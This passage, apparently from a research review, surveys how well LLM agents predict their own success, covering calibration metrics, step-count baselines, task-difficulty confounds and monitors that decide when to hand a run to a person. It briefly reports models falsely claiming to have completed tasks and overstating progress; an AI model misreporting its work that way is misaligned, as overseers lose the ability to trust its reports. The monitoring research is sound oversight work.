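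| Runs that got this far | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Mean forecast | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The TC-ECE was 0.125. Averaged over all 954 checkpoints, the forecasts were only about one percentage point above the success rate, because the early and late gaps almost canceled out. The gap averaged −0.096 over the first two steps and +0.286 over the last three, and the late gap was larger than the early one in all 5,000 resamples.

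The agent was overconfident at late steps because it lowered its forecasts too little as the search went on. Between step 3 and step 6, the mean forecast fell from 84% to 45%, but the success rate fell further, from 68% to 13%, because most of the runs that found the answer had already ended. An agent that ignored the step count and always forecast 65.7% would have had a larger gap at step 6, of +0.52.

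Recalibration changed the early gaps far more than the late ones. Lin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each forecast with the success rate observed for similar forecasts and never reverses their order. They fitted it on each half of the runs and applied it to the other. The TC-ECE fell to 0.028, which looks excellent, but the gap at step 4 hardly changed and the gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew. The method applied the same correction at every step, so a forecast of 50% received the same replacement at step 1, where most runs succeeded, as at step 6, where most failed.

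The worst-group figures would not have revealed the original problem. Lin and colleagues computed them only for steps with at least 30 forecasts, which excluded steps 5 and 6, where the gaps were largest. Before recalibration, the ratio of worst-group to pooled ECE was 2.3, close to the simulated null's median of 2.2 and within its 95% range of 1.13 to 5.02. The ratio stood out only after recalibration, when it was 9.3. A signed gap needs fewer runs than a binned ECE does, so it is better to show small groups with their sizes than to leave them out.

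### How much evidence do 954 forecasts contain?

The forecasts cover only 300 outcomes, so treating each forecast as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. The remedy is to draw 300 whole runs at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, recompute every measure, and do this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recomputed values for each measure gives its 95% interval.

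On HotpotQA, the interval for the TC-ECE was about ±0.032 when Lin and colleagues resampled runs and ±0.027 when they resampled single checkpoints. The difference grows with run length, and it is small here because the runs averaged only 3.2 steps. If an agent attempts the same task several times, the attempts share that task's difficulty, so the resampling should draw whole tasks. Hathidara resampled whole tasks, and Lin and colleagues resampled whole games in ALFWorld.

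Any forecast fitted to data has to be refitted in every resample. Otherwise the interval doesn't account for how the correction might differ with a different set of runs. For the recalibrated forecast on HotpotQA, the interval for the TC-ECE was 0.018 to 0.076 without refitting and 0.017 to 0.133 with it. Without refitting, a forecast based on the step count also seemed better calibrated than the agent's own, but with refitting, the interval for the difference included zero.

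### The step count as a competitor

A live monitor can always count the steps taken so far. If long runs tend to fail, this count alone predicts success to some extent, so an agent's forecast is worth collecting only if it adds information beyond the step count. In the ten-run example, forecasts based on the step count would be 70% at checkpoint 1 and 40% at checkpoint 2. These forecasts are calibrated at both checkpoints, and their AUROC over all 15 is 0.64, even though they can't distinguish between runs at the same checkpoint.

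The final length of a run, however, is unknown while the run is in progress. In the same example, every run that ends before checkpoint 2 succeeds. A forecaster given the final lengths in advance would have an AUROC of 0.86 at checkpoint 1, even with no information about the repairs. Final length also predicts success in real data. On HotpotQA, 77.1% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13.3% of those that reached the limit of six.

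| Forecast on HotpotQA | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated forecast | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Same, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences so far | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step count | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Step count and final length | 0.097 | 0.204 | 0.645 |

The last forecast has the best Brier score and AUROC only because it uses information that isn't available during a run. Among the others, the agent's forecast ranks runs slightly better than the step count but is less well calibrated. Neither difference is statistically significant after Lin and colleagues correct for making twelve comparisons. The agent's unadjusted probabilities have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 62.6%, the success rate over all checkpoints, which would score about 0.234. The running product of step confidences has the highest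 AUROC of the forecasts available during a run, and its advantage over the step count remains significant after the correction.

A graph's horizontal axis can also make an analysis depend on final length, though less visibly. Many studies divide each run into tenths or quarters, but these positions can't be determined until the run ends. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on long research tasks and found that stated confidence had a mean AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through a run and 0.85 at the end. They also left out runs of fewer than 11 steps. Both rules are sound for describing completed runs, but a live monitor could not apply them because they require knowing the final length.

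Plotting calibration by step number or by fraction of the run completed can change whether an agent appears underconfident or overconfident. On HotpotQA, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of its runs. A three-step run has no checkpoint in its first quarter, since its first step completes a third of the run. The first quarter therefore contains only the opening steps of the 55 runs that lasted four steps or more, and most of those runs failed.

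### Does the pattern hold for other models and longer runs?

Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran two open models in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, "early" means the first two steps on HotpotQA and the first ten in ALFWorld, and "late" means step 4 onwards on HotpotQA and the last ten steps in ALFWorld.

| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
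|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Every model was more overconfident late in a run than early, and only the two Qwen models started out underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated on the same questions. Gemini's runs were so short that only 13 forecasts fell into the late group, which makes the size of its late gap between confidence and accuracy very uncertain.

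Whether the forecast beat the step count depended on the model. Gemini's runs were all of similar length, so the step count had an AUROC of 0.495, about the same as chance. Gemini's forecast ranked runs significantly better, but its calibration error was more than 0.2 higher. The result was the opposite in ALFWorld.

| Forecast in ALFWorld | TC-ECE, Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC, Qwen3.5-9B | TC-ECE, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B |
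|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated forecast | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Same, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.549 | below 0.001 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences so far | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step count | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, which means that a randomly chosen forecast from a failed run was usually higher than one from a successful run. Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor would do better to ignore the forecast than to trust it. That is right for a monitor that compares forecasts made at different steps. But the signed gaps imply that Llama's mean forecast rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten. Few successful runs reached those last steps, so this rise alone could push the pooled AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC therefore doesn't show that, among runs at the same step, those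 with higher forecasts were more likely to fail.

Recalibration gave Llama's forecast an almost perfect TC-ECE by removing all its information. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the forecasts, so its best fit replaced nearly all of them with 11.0%, the success rate over all checkpoints. This forecast would have ranked first on calibration error alone.

More labelled runs would not have improved ranking. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues varied the number of runs used for fitting. With 25 runs, the recalibrated forecast and the step count were each better calibrated than the agent's raw forecast in about three quarters of resamples, and with 200 runs they almost always were. The step count's AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed near 0.56 throughout.

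These experiments cover four models and two kinds of task, but they provide little evidence about long runs, where it matters most. All the long runs come from small open models in one simulated household. The only frontier model was tested on short tasks, where two thirds of the Qwen2.5-32B runs had exactly three steps. Llama's results also omit 96 of 512 scheduled runs, because Lin and colleagues discarded the whole batch when the planner that supplied the step labels took too long. Late overconfidence appeared in every set of runs, so it is worth checking for in any agent. Its size, and whether the agent's stated confidence is a better predictor than the step count, have to be measured separately for each agent and task.

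### Hard tasks and bad runs

A forecaster can also look informative just by separating easy tasks from hard ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two repair tasks from the Django project. An agent solved the first in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A forecaster that gives a 90% chance of success for every attempt at the first task and 10% for every attempt at the second is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same forecast.

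In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the success-failure pairs used to compute a pooled AUROC came from different tasks or different models. A forecaster that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. In comparisons between successes and failures of the same model on the same task, monitors applied to the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents.

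Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Knowing which tasks are hard helps a user decide where to spend money or which model to assign. Deciding whether to stop a run in progress requires comparing it with other attempts at the same task. In replays with a fixed budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Hathidara separates out the effects of step count and task difficulty by restricting which forecasts the AUROC compares. For an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.689 for all pairs of forecasts, 0.825 between the average forecasts for different tasks, and 0.606 between successful and failed attempts at the same task. The last figure comes from only the 20 tasks that had both kinds of attempt, and its 95% interval is 0.515 to 0.696. The step count alone had a higher AUROC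 than the agent's forecasts over whole runs, but it fell to 0.5, or chance, in the first three steps, when a warning would be most useful.

### Equal risk, different responses

A calibrated forecast gives the chance of failure if the agent continues, but it doesn't show whether doing something else would help. Suppose two booking agents have searched for flights to the wrong San José, and each has a 20% chance of ending with the right ticket if it continues. The first has not paid yet, so a person who takes over would notice the wrong airport and get the right ticket 95% of the time. The second has already bought a non-refundable ticket and can get the right one only if the airline agrees to change the booking. The airline is equally likely to agree whoever asks, so a person who takes over would still have a 20% chance.

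The **intervention advantage** captures the difference. For an intervention $i$, such as handing the task to a person, and a history $h$ of the run so far, it is the expected utility of intervening minus that of continuing:

$$A_i(h)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{intervene with } i,\,h]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},\,h]$$

If the right ticket is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a handover subtracts 0.05, the advantage of handing over is 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.20 = +0.70 for the first agent and 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.05 for the second. Both runs have the same forecast of 20%, so any threshold on it gives the same decision for both.

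Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often this happens. They restored saved points in ALFWorld runs by small open models and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting from each one. Where a learned score put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of points and quitting at 48%, and both kinds of point were mixed together across the range of scores.

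Recalibration can't separate them, because it changes the numbers without changing their order. In the same experiments, a standard correction cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average utility lost, compared with always choosing the best option, stayed at 0.318. Training a monitor to predict the utility of a handover instead of the risk of failure reduced the average utility lost from 0.513 to 0.094, with the same inputs and the same type of model.

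Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called. A monitor that responded to the risk of failure handed over in 48% of runs, and 37% of runs succeeded. A monitor trained on the results of interventions handed over in 35% of runs, and 45% of runs succeeded. Handing over every time led to a 40% success rate. The monitors could also quit, so the improvement may have come from better decisions about when to hand over, when to quit, or both. The benefit was much smaller on three other benchmarks, and on HotpotQA it was not statistically significant.

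Calibration is still useful when the alternative has a fixed value. If stopping is always worth 0.3 and success is worth 1, the agent should stop whenever its chance of success is below 30%. The user can set that threshold from the values of the outcomes alone only if the forecast is calibrated. The difficulty comes when the value of intervening changes during the run, as when the agent pays for a ticket.

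An intervention can also ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict failure and let it either undo the agent's last action or add a warning. Its AUROC was 0.94, but this was measured on 1,372 steps from only 21 tasks and may partly reflect differences in difficulty. On HotpotQA, the interventions reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to at most 38.5%. For another agent, GLM-4.7, recalibration cut the predictor's ECE from 0.355 to 0.150, but the success rate when actions could be undone fell from 70.3% to 68.7%.

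Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$. In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues found a failure rate of 89%, a rescue rate of about 12% and a ruin rate of about 56% for Qwen-3-8B. The threshold is therefore about 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of 4 to 5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the warnings raised success by 2.8 points. The pilot predicted the right direction, but only about five of its 50 tasks succeeded without intervention in a typical repetition, so the estimated ruin rate rests on very few tasks.

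## Can agents predict their own success before, during and after a task?

Agents can predict their own success only roughly. In most experiments, they expected to succeed far more often than they did, whether they gave the forecast before starting, while working or after finishing. They often gave higher forecasts to tasks they succeeded at than to tasks they failed, but in software repair their forecasts separated the two only slightly better than chance. Findings are mixed on whether agents become more or less confident as they work.

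### Predictions before writing any code

Barkan and colleagues started with short tasks, showing Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python problems and asking how likely a single attempt was to be correct. They told the models not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Reasoning models had to give their estimates without reasoning first, because otherwise they could have solved the problem in their hidden reasoning and rated the finished answer. The models then attempted the problems in separate sessions.

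Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Among the Claude models, which ranged from the 3.5 generation to Sonnet 4.5, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and ranking tended to improve. The Llama models and the GPT models, up to GPT-5.1, showed no such trend. The Claude results are an exception to the same researchers' conclusion in an earlier post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, that a model's ability appeared unrelated to its awareness of that ability.

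### A game in which failure costs money

In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, a model played a contractor who received nine offers in a row, each to solve one of the Python problems. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Earlier offers, solutions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

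The researchers used 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They swapped some problems for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Each model played all $2^9=512$ possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable offers, so at every point in the game the next contract was equally likely to be solvable or unsolvable. A perfect forecaster would accept half of the offers and earn an average of $0.50 per offer. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, as would declining every offer.

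If $p$ is the chance of success, accepting earns an average of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ dollars. An agent maximizing average profit should therefore accept whenever $p$ is above 50%. Suppose it forecasts a 90% chance of success for every solvable contract and 70% for every unsolvable one. It ranks the contracts perfectly, but it accepts them all. By its own forecasts it should make $0.60 per offer, or $5.40 over the nine, but on average it makes nothing. If it lowered every forecast by 30 percentage points, it would accept only the solvable contracts and earn the full $0.50 per offer. If only 35% of the contracts were solvable, accepting everything would lose an average of $0.30 per offer.

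GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profit rose, and since it got no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, the gain came from accepting fewer offers. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also earned much more by the end, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model's average forecast of success stayed above the correct 50%.

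Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions, given their forecasts. They found that a model with a given profit so far nearly always accepted offers above a certain forecast, $p_T$, and declined those below it. At exactly this threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If $u(w)$ is the value the model places on having $w$ dollars, then

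$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)}=\frac{1-p_T}{p_T}$$

At a threshold of 70%, gaining the next dollar is worth only 3/7 as much to the model as keeping the last one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, so a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts led to a large drop in acceptances.

The value $u$ always rose with wealth, which the researchers also count as a sign of rationality. But the right-hand side of the second equation is positive for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so $u$ has to rise whatever the model does. Their evidence therefore shows only that the models used a threshold consistently, and this consistency may partly reflect the format, since each model gave its forecast and its decision in the same line. The researchers also instructed the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat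 past failures as a sign of overconfidence, which may have made them more cautious.

### Asking again after every tool call

In the third experiment, each model worked on 499 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, forecasting its own success after every tool call and giving a final estimate after submitting. Barkan and colleagues told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. They tested five OpenAI settings (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning) and five Claude settings, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning.

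All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten settings ranked tasks significantly better after submission than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The Sonnet models' ranking improved at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they were failing, and their ranking became worse than it was at the start. Several Sonnet models recovered when asked to reflect on the submitted fix. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, although reasoning usually improves calibration on single questions.

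### A fresh copy of the model as forecaster

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 107 lines across four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent saw the issue and the code. During the attempt, it saw the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. After the attempt, it saw the issue and the code with the finished patch applied. It could read and search files but not run anything.

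The table shows the mean forecast at each stage. The pre-attempt figures for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 come from adding each model's published overconfidence to its success rate.

| Model | Before | 25% of run | 50% of run | 75% of run | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
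| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Every average estimate was too high except Opus 4.5's at the 75% mark. Gemini 3 Pro predicted success on almost every task before starting. Both the forecasts made beforehand and those made from the finished patch had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of the model's own success rate. The constant forecast would have scored 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Opus, where lower is better. In the same order, the forecasts made beforehand scored 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34, and those made from the finished patch scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Of all the estimates for failed attempts, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts put it below 30%.

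The next table gives the AUROC, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | Before | 25% of run | 50% of run | 75% of run | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

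For all three models, the assessor ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after seeing the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues call this consistency suggestive but acknowledge that none of the differences is statistically significant. The intervals overlap almost completely, and all four include or touch 0.5. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all agree in direction a quarter of the time, and these three aren't independent because all the models attempted the same 100 tasks. The data are too weak to show that forecasts made beforehand are better, and they give no evidence that reading the patch helped.

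### Why a finished patch may not help

Extra information shouldn't make a good forecaster's predictions worse, because it can ignore whatever isn't useful. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the assessor more confident and distracts it from how hard the task is. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Beforehand, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the worker might not know the exact name of the setting in the underlying browser engine. The assessor that saw the patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

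Raising the estimate from 45% to 82% multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. That is justified only if successful attempts are about 5.6 times as likely as failed ones to produce a patch like this one. But capable models write plausible code even when they are wrong. Suppose 95% of correct patches and 85% of wrong ones look sound to an assessor reading them. An assessor that starts from GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate of 35% should then raise its estimate only to 38% after seeing a patch that looks sound. An assessor built on the same model as the worker may also miss the same errors, although a small check with patches from a different model still found overconfidence.

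One example may be unrepresentative, and the averages only partly support the explanation. GPT-5.2-Codex was slightly more confident after seeing the patch than before the attempt, while Opus 4.5 was slightly less confident and Gemini much less. Stronger support comes from comparing the finished patch with the record of the work three quarters of the way through. All three models were more confident about the patch, by 26 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 10 for Gemini and 44 for Opus. The record contains false starts and failed commands that don't appear in the patch. Telling the assessor to look for bugs lowered its forecasts, which also suggests that it normally overrates patches.

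Extra information did little to help agents predict runtime either. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used tasks in which an agent must rewrite a program from scratch, given only the compiled version and its documentation. It asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to predict how long a task would take from the task description alone, from the description and the documentation, or after using tools to explore the working environment. More information did not consistently reduce the error, and it increased GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates, which were already too high.

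### Why did confidence rise in one study and fall in the other?

In one study, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. In another, which differed from the first in at least four ways, forecasts from Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% to 17%.

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | The acting model, in its own conversation | A separate assessor reading the record |
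| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, which is harder |
| Claude models | Sonnet models up to 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
| Measured at | Each tool call, including finished runs | 25%, 50% and 75% of each run, all before the end |

The model alone probably doesn't explain this, because forecasts from GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro also fell during the run in the second study. Something about that study's tasks or method probably lowers forecasts in general. The model does seem to affect the size of the drop, which was 41 points for Opus 4.5 and 20 points for each of the other two.

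The fall in confidence was not a useful warning of failure. For GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini, it had no significant relationship to the outcome. Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). These results suggest that task difficulty does not explain the fall. If agents had lost confidence because they saw signs of trouble on harder tasks, it should have fallen mainly on the tasks they failed.

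A separate assessor also has reasons for doubt that the acting model lacks. Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the acting model had found the cause of the problem and whether there were signs of confusion. An unfinished repair can look bad on all three counts and still succeed. The acting model, by contrast, has access to its planned next steps. It also has access to its earlier forecasts, which may limit how much it revises them.

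The forecaster's role can't be the whole explanation either, because acting agents can also lose confidence. When Li and colleagues tested agents on long web-research tasks, the agents' average stated confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, though only 31% of runs succeeded.

The fourth difference, which has received less attention, is how the studies handle finished runs. When a model submitted its fix early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to all the remaining steps. This keeps every task in the average, but the averages for late steps then mix running and finished attempts. If agents forecast a 60% chance of success while working and 90% when they submit, and half of the runs have ended by step 30, the average at that step is 75%, even though no agent became more confident before finishing. Kaddour and colleagues' three checkpoints never include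 a finished run, and forecasts in their study also jumped once the assessor saw a finished patch. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with an agent that doubts its success until the work is done.

The role of the forecaster and the treatment of finished runs are the most likely causes, and the harder tasks may have contributed. Neither study varied one factor at a time. To settle the question, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks and ask both the acting model and a fresh copy to predict success at the same points.

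### When does a forecast during a run mean anything?

While an agent is still looking for an approach, its confidence rating may apply to one it will soon abandon. Li and colleagues describe an agent trying to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried and abandoned different combinations of clues. Then it found a promising page, and by the seventh step its confidence was 95%.

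On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. Li and colleagues detected these changes by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which missed about a quarter of the changes that people had marked. In the five steps before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to success, with correlations below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlations had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. The same pattern held among tasks of similar difficulty.

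These agents' confidence halfway through a run was therefore of little use for predicting failure. If a monitor had flagged every run with confidence below 80% at that point, 68% of the flagged runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of the run, 95% of the runs below the same threshold had failed, but the threshold caught fewer than half of all failures.

Forecasts were more informative on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Halfway through a task, the AUROC was 0.72 for GLM-4.7, 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B. Li and colleagues think this is because commands change files, which commits an agent to its approach in a way that opening a web page does not. The agents did change direction less often on these tasks, but a wide range of difficulty among the tasks could also raise the AUROC.

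By the end of a Terminal-Bench run, agents' predictions of their own success had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, assessors that read a finished patch scored 0.51 to 0.58. The agents had run commands and seen the results, while the assessors could only read. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the agents' advantage comes from seeing the results.

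### Eight newer models in a simulated home

In household tasks, an agent can often see whether it has succeeded. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models from late 2026 control of a body in a simulated building. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, which ranged from waving a hand to finding and eating bread and then lying down. After every action, the model received a picture and a list of visible objects with their states. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once without telling the model, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding.

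Before, during and after each task, the model listed the requirements that it expected to meet, or believed it had met, and stated its confidence that the list was exactly right. This differs slightly from forecasting success, because a model could be 90% confident that it would meet only some requirements, such as washing its face but not finding the bread. But in most forecasts, the model predicted complete success. It also reported which requirements it had met so far and whether its last action had made progress, changed nothing or undone something.

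| Model | ECE before | ECE during | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.353 | 0.348 | 0.270 | 0.872 | 0.806 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.144 | 0.092 | 0.137 | 0.736 | 0.865 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.345 | 0.271 | 0.190 | 0.772 | 0.817 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.261 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.758 | 0.835 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.336 | 0.187 | 0.130 | 0.797 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.492 | 0.445 | 0.331 | 0.715 | 0.689 |
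| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.354 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.401 | 0.330 | 0.221 | 0.768 | 0.738 |

Calibration error was lower after the task than before it for every model, and the final reports were more often correct than the first forecasts. The added information helped here, probably because the agent could see much of what determined success, such as whether the key was on the table in the picture. The assessor of a software patch, by contrast, never sees the hidden tests. Ranking improved for only five of the eight models. With 100 runs per model, some of these changes may be due to chance.

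The AUROC values are much higher than in software repair, but the newer models may not be better at judging their own abilities. The 100 tasks include 15 simple body movements and 35 combinations of several goals, so a model could rank them quite well by difficulty alone.

Models were worse at tracking what they had already achieved. Their estimates of how much of the task was complete became less accurate as the run went on, and were 11 to 22 percentage points too high in its later part. Early in a run, an agent is usually right to report that nothing is finished, but later it has to check both that its new actions worked and that earlier results still hold.

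Errors in judging single steps then carried over into the forecast. In one run, a model that was supposed to eat bread picked up an eggplant and ate it, reporting progress with 99% and then 96% confidence. When models wrongly reported progress but kept their forecast, their confidence in the forecast tended to rise, though less than after real progress. When they also changed the forecast, the share of the task they expected to complete rose by 31 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points. Explicit error messages usually lowered confidence, but a silent failure, like the search for the wrong San José, gives no such signal.

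Models kept the same forecast from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and about nine in ten of those unchanged forecasts predicted that every requirement would be met. When models revised a forecast, accuracy rose by 36 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model. Each model could see its earlier reports, which may have encouraged it to repeat them.

Because the confidence figures were informative, Yang and colleagues could use results from other tasks to correct the figures' overall level. This reduced the ECE of forecasts made before the task to between 0.07 and 0.13. The correction also lowered the ECE of Gemini 3.8 Flash's reports on single steps from 0.204 to 0.0003, but it did so by giving every report nearly the same confidence. The original AUROC was only 0.53, so those reports contained little information to preserve.

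### Are newer models better at this?

Newer models still tend to be overconfident about their success, and more capable models are not reliably better at predicting it. In the simulated home, GPT-6.1 Terra was better than GPT-6.1 Sol at both completing tasks and judging its own progress, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was better than Claude Sonnet 5.5 at both, although readers might expect the opposite from the product names. Among the 2025 models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded most often, but before starting a task it was about as overconfident as Opus 4.5.

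Model size may matter more among open models. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' forecasts of their own success when they have seen only the description of a command-line task. On the easier of two benchmarks, mean forecasts exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, as models also do on hard single questions.

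Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated how long tasks would take them, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. In a preliminary test on the program-rewriting tasks, GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5, while Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes and took 85. Each model gave roughly the same forecast for most tasks. According to the fitted trend, a run that lasted ten times as long had a forecast only 1.5 times as long for GPT-5.5 and 1.7 times as long for Opus 4.8. Opus was closer mainly because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual forecast.

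Developers' reports add little evidence so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim to have completed a task. The card's table of contents lists no test of success forecasts. An agent can be honest about what it has done and still be overconfident about whether it worked. For example, it might truthfully report that it has submitted a patch and give a 90% chance that the hidden tests will pass, when such patches pass only a third of the time.

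## How reliable are outside judges of an agent's work?

Researchers can score an agent's forecast only after a checker has decided whether the run succeeded, and the choice of checker can change the score. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed a GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, and found that it had completed 42.3% of the tasks. The success rate was 25.6% under WebArena's rule-based checks and 50.0% according to a judge model, also GPT-4o. If the agent had forecast a 45% chance of success every time, it would look overconfident by about 3 percentage points against the experts' labels and 19 against the rules, but underconfident by 5 against the judge model's labels.

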